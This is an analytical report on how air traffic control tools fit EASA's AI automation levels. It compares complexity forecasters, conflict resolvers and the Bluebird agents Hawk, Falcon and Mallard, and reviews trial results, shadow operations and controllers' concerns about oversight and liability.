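SafeTeam's tool for en-route control is used further in advance than a conflict resolver. CORDIS describes it as a measure of traffic complexity in a sector, including possible interactions between aircraft, built into a digital assistant called Victor5. It is meant for planning sectors and balancing traffic against capacity. The tool is Level 1A because a complexity measure supports analysis. It would become Level 1B if it recommended splitting a busy sector in two.

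The person who uses the forecast may not be the person who suffers from its errors. A supervisor who trusts a low figure could leave a sector undivided, and the controller working it would then have too much traffic. SafeTeam Consortium lists several weaknesses that make this more likely:

- The tool had no way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy as traffic changed.
- It did not appear to show how uncertain its forecasts were.
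- It did not allow for differences in procedures between regions, such as London and Scotland, or in controllers' experience.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's review, carried out during development, also found no certification route designed for advisory tools of this kind and no clear division of liability between developer, provider and controller. These problems arise at the lowest human-facing level in EASA's scheme, and a 2A system would have all of them as well as new ones.

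AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, also covers air traffic planning, specifically how to divide airspace into sectors and manage the flow of flights through them. Software that advised a supervisor on where to draw the sector boundaries would be Level 1B, while software that redrew them itself would reach Level 2 and change the work of several controllers at once.

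The SESAR project MAHALO studied conflict resolution. Its researchers asked whether a machine should solve conflicts as the individual controller would (conformance) or explain its solution well (transparency), and varied both in simulations with working controllers. They found no simple advantage for either. Earlier results had been more encouraging about conformance. In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst showed 16 controllers resolutions that were sometimes disguised replays of their own past solutions. The controllers accepted these replays more often than different solutions and responded to them faster, but still rejected some of them.

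Acceptance is a doubtful goal for a system whose safety depends on a human check. A resolver trained to copy one controller's habits will tend to share that controller's blind spots, so its mistakes will look right to the person who has to catch them. Matching the controller's habits could therefore make a 2A system more pleasant to use but the controller's veto less effective. It would also cause trouble at shift changes, since the next controller may prefer turns to descents.

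The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has come closer to collaboration. In *The Automation Evolves* (2022), Ingrid Gerdes and colleagues describe a highly automated working position where one person works with a digital controller. A digital planner that only drafted agreements with neighbouring sectors for the controller to approve would be at 1B or 2A. If it agreed the height at which an aircraft would enter the sector and told the controller afterwards, it would make some decisions relatively independently, as a 2B system does, and those decisions would affect people in two sectors.

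DLR's LOKI project studied what role such a partner should have, although its published concept is for a cockpit. Papenfuß and colleagues observe that trust can replace explanations in human aviation teams, because people accept that a colleague is the expert. For example, an executive controller rarely asks a planner to justify an agreed level. The executive would have to work with a digital planner for many shifts before trusting it in the same way, and until then its explanations would add to the executive's work.

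### Agents that control a sector

Project Bluebird has published the most detailed results on software that acts as a controller. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. Its agents work in a "digital twin", a simulation of UK en-route airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the twin's interface through which qualified controllers can assess the agents.

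*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AI agents were tested on a version of the course that NATS gives new trainees. The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents could practise on copies of those exercises. For the examination, each agent controlled three unseen half-hour scenarios while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then graded each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

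One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes that meet the safety constraints.

| Agent and date | Skills it passed | Skills it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

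A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill, so neither passed. Hawk improved quickly after its developers changed its rules to spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

The safety grade is more informative than a count of near misses would be. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum, and neither did Hawk in the runs on which the assessor based the safety comments. But trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that stay safe even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or no further instruction follows. The assessor found six cases where Hawk failed to do this, and one unsafe clearance.

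Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is also very little evidence. By the same rule of thumb that applies to speech errors, it is compatible with a true rate of two losses an hour. The instructors' judgement of technique provides some further evidence. A controller supervising Hawk at 2A would find it hard to veto a clearance that is safe only in the expected wind, because the aircraft looks normal on the radar.

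The grades seem reasonably sound. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically. "Moderate" would be a fairer description of this agreement than "strong", the term Carvell and colleagues use, but the instructors were at least as consistent in scoring the agents as in scoring the trainees.

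Carvell and colleagues excluded communication and human factors from the examination, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The agents sent instructions through software, with no radio and no human partner in the sector. The examination therefore measured whether an agent could do a controller's technical work alone, but not the shared awareness, reallocation of tasks or dialogue that EASA's Level 2B adds.

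A third agent, Mallard, is better suited to a human supervisor. Kent, De Ath and colleagues describe it in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026). They designed it for airspace with fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. With headings in steps of five degrees and 20 flight levels, a controller can choose from 72 × 20 = 1,440 combinations for each aircraft. Using three lanes instead of headings reduces this to 3 × 20 = 60.

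Mallard repeats a cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes an efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector and for those due within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates up to an hour ahead, with variations in the wind and in pilots' response times.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries solutions from a ranked list that controllers would recognise, such as moving both to parallel lanes.
4. It simulates the whole sector again, in case the solution has created a new conflict, and backtracks if it has.
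5. It issues each clearance when the aircraft reach the right positions relative to each other.

One simulated case is a loss of communication, in which aircraft follow their last clearance for 15 minutes with no further instructions. Mallard is meant to reject any plan that would be unsafe in that case. This could be the design's most valuable feature for a human supervisor. If every clearance left 15 safe minutes, a controller who distrusted the next one could block it and still have time to work out an alternative, which would give "full authority" a much firmer basis than an override button does.

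A plan that can change every few seconds may change while the controller is still reading it, so a 2A version would have to freeze each proposal long enough for the controller to check it. The evidence so far is thin. Kent and colleagues report preliminary walkthroughs with UK controllers and tests in simplified scenarios.

On the five questions, SafeTeam's tool, MAHALO's advice and Mallard compare as follows:

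| Question | SafeTeam complexity tool | MAHALO resolver | Mallard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | The supervisor's or planner's | The controller's | The sector's, with no partner specified |
| Who decides? | The supervisor or planner | The controller | Mallard |
| Can the division of tasks change? | No | No | There is no division to change |
| Is awareness shared? | One way, through a complexity figure | One way, through explanations | One way, through plans and reasons |
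| Is there two-way dialogue? | No | Only acceptance or rejection | No |

None of the three matches 2B. Mallard has more authority than a 2B system needs and almost none of the teamwork.

The Bluebird agents may not have an AI level. EASA's scheme does not bind the UK, which has left the agency. Even under that scheme, Issue 02 covers only systems with machine learning, and Hawk is a set of hand-written rules while Falcon is an optimiser. ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, is also outside Issue 02's scope because it relies on heuristics, though Carvell and colleagues consider it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions. Mallard could qualify if its simulation used learned models to predict trajectories. It might also count as symbolic AI under Proposed Issue 03, since its search through a library of strategies is closer to reasoning from stored knowledge than Hawk's decision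 tree is.

### From simulation to live traffic

Aerospace America reported that the Bluebird partners planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time information about aircraft. EASA may come to accept similar evidence, since mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to gain experience.

A shadow trial can show whether software copes with messy data and real traffic, but it is limited as a test of conflict resolution. If the agent would have descended aircraft B and the controller turns aircraft A instead, the real aircraft follow the controller, and nobody learns how the agent's solution would have turned out. Because the agent stays silent, the trial also cannot show how a controller would work with it. Evidence for 2A or 2B would still have to come from simulations in which people and software share the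 traffic.

### What providers and controllers want

Service providers mainly want help with growing traffic. CANSO, their trade association, has published an account of Bluebird that acknowledges the agents failed their first trial, but attributes this to processing power and describes the agent's "method and logic" as sound. Processing power may explain one agent's speed, but it does not explain the assessor's remarks about missed exit levels and underdeveloped plans, or why Hawk improved when its developers rewrote its logic.

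Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) also suggest less ambitious uses for the digital twin, which could support controller training, demand forecasting and decision-support tools. These would be far easier to bring into a control room than an agent that issues clearances. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) likewise describes the project as long-term research into how AI could support air traffic management.

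Controllers' associations would limit AI to Level 1. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) restates the federation's policy that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic controller). That policy would rule out a 2A resolver that acts unless someone objects, as well as everything at 2B. The paper repeats EASA's definitions of cooperation and collaboration without disputing them, but the policy is incompatible with both in the form EASA intends.

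The federation also wants a controller's responsibility to fall proportionately as automation increases and the controller becomes less able to intervene, whereas EASA assumes that accountability does not change at Level 2. The conflict example supports the federation's position at 2B, where a clearance can reach the pilot before the controller has seen it. It supports that position less strongly at 2A if the controller has several minutes to refuse. IFATCA raises a harder case, in which a controller ignores optional advice they believe is wrong and two aircraft then come too close. It expects the controller to be blamed. If controllers expect this too, some will accept advice they distrust, and a system classified as 1B will in effect make the decisions.

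Two of IFATCA's other concerns apply to the digital planner. Talking to a colleague helps keep controllers alert and motivated, and replacing one of the pair with an assistant would remove much of that contact. Controllers may also lose skills, and if a provider does not train them to prevent this, IFATCA wants it to reduce traffic during a system failure to a level they can still handle. That is reasonable, but it would cut capacity at the worst time for a provider that probably bought the system to handle more aircraft.

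Controllers complain that developers consult them too late. Under EASA's objective CO-05, applicants should involve end users from planning onwards, but IFATCA says that controllers often first see a tool in the simulator or during validation. By then it is expensive to change who sends the clearance. The complaint about late consultation does not depend on controllers' interest in protecting their jobs or on providers' interest in handling more flights with the same staff.

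| Function | Level claimed | Level the text implies | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict probe for climbs | 1A, by EASA | 1A | Little, while it only analyses |
| Sequencing of arrivals | 1B, by EASA | 1B | Which controller may depart from the sequence, and whether there is time to |
| Conflict detection and resolution | 2A, by EASA | Anything from 1B to 3A | Who approves and sends the clearance |
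| Routine flights given to software | None found | 2A with a fixed rule and a usable veto, otherwise 2B or higher | Who owns a conflict between a human's aircraft and the software's |
| SafeTeam sector complexity | None found | 1A | Whether it will go on to recommend splitting sectors |
| AI4REALNET sector planning | None found | 1B | Whether a supervisor approves each new division |
| MAHALO conflict advice | None, as it predates the split | 1B | Whether automatic sending after acceptance makes it 2A |
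| DLR digital controller | None, as it predates the split | 2B if it makes agreements alone, otherwise 1B or 2A | How far it acts before the controller approves |
| Hawk and Falcon | None found | None under Issue 02, as neither is described as machine learning | What role a human partner would have |
| Mallard | None found | 2A if a controller can veto each clearance, 3A or 3B if it runs the sector | Whether it contains learned models, and whether its plans stay still long enough to check |
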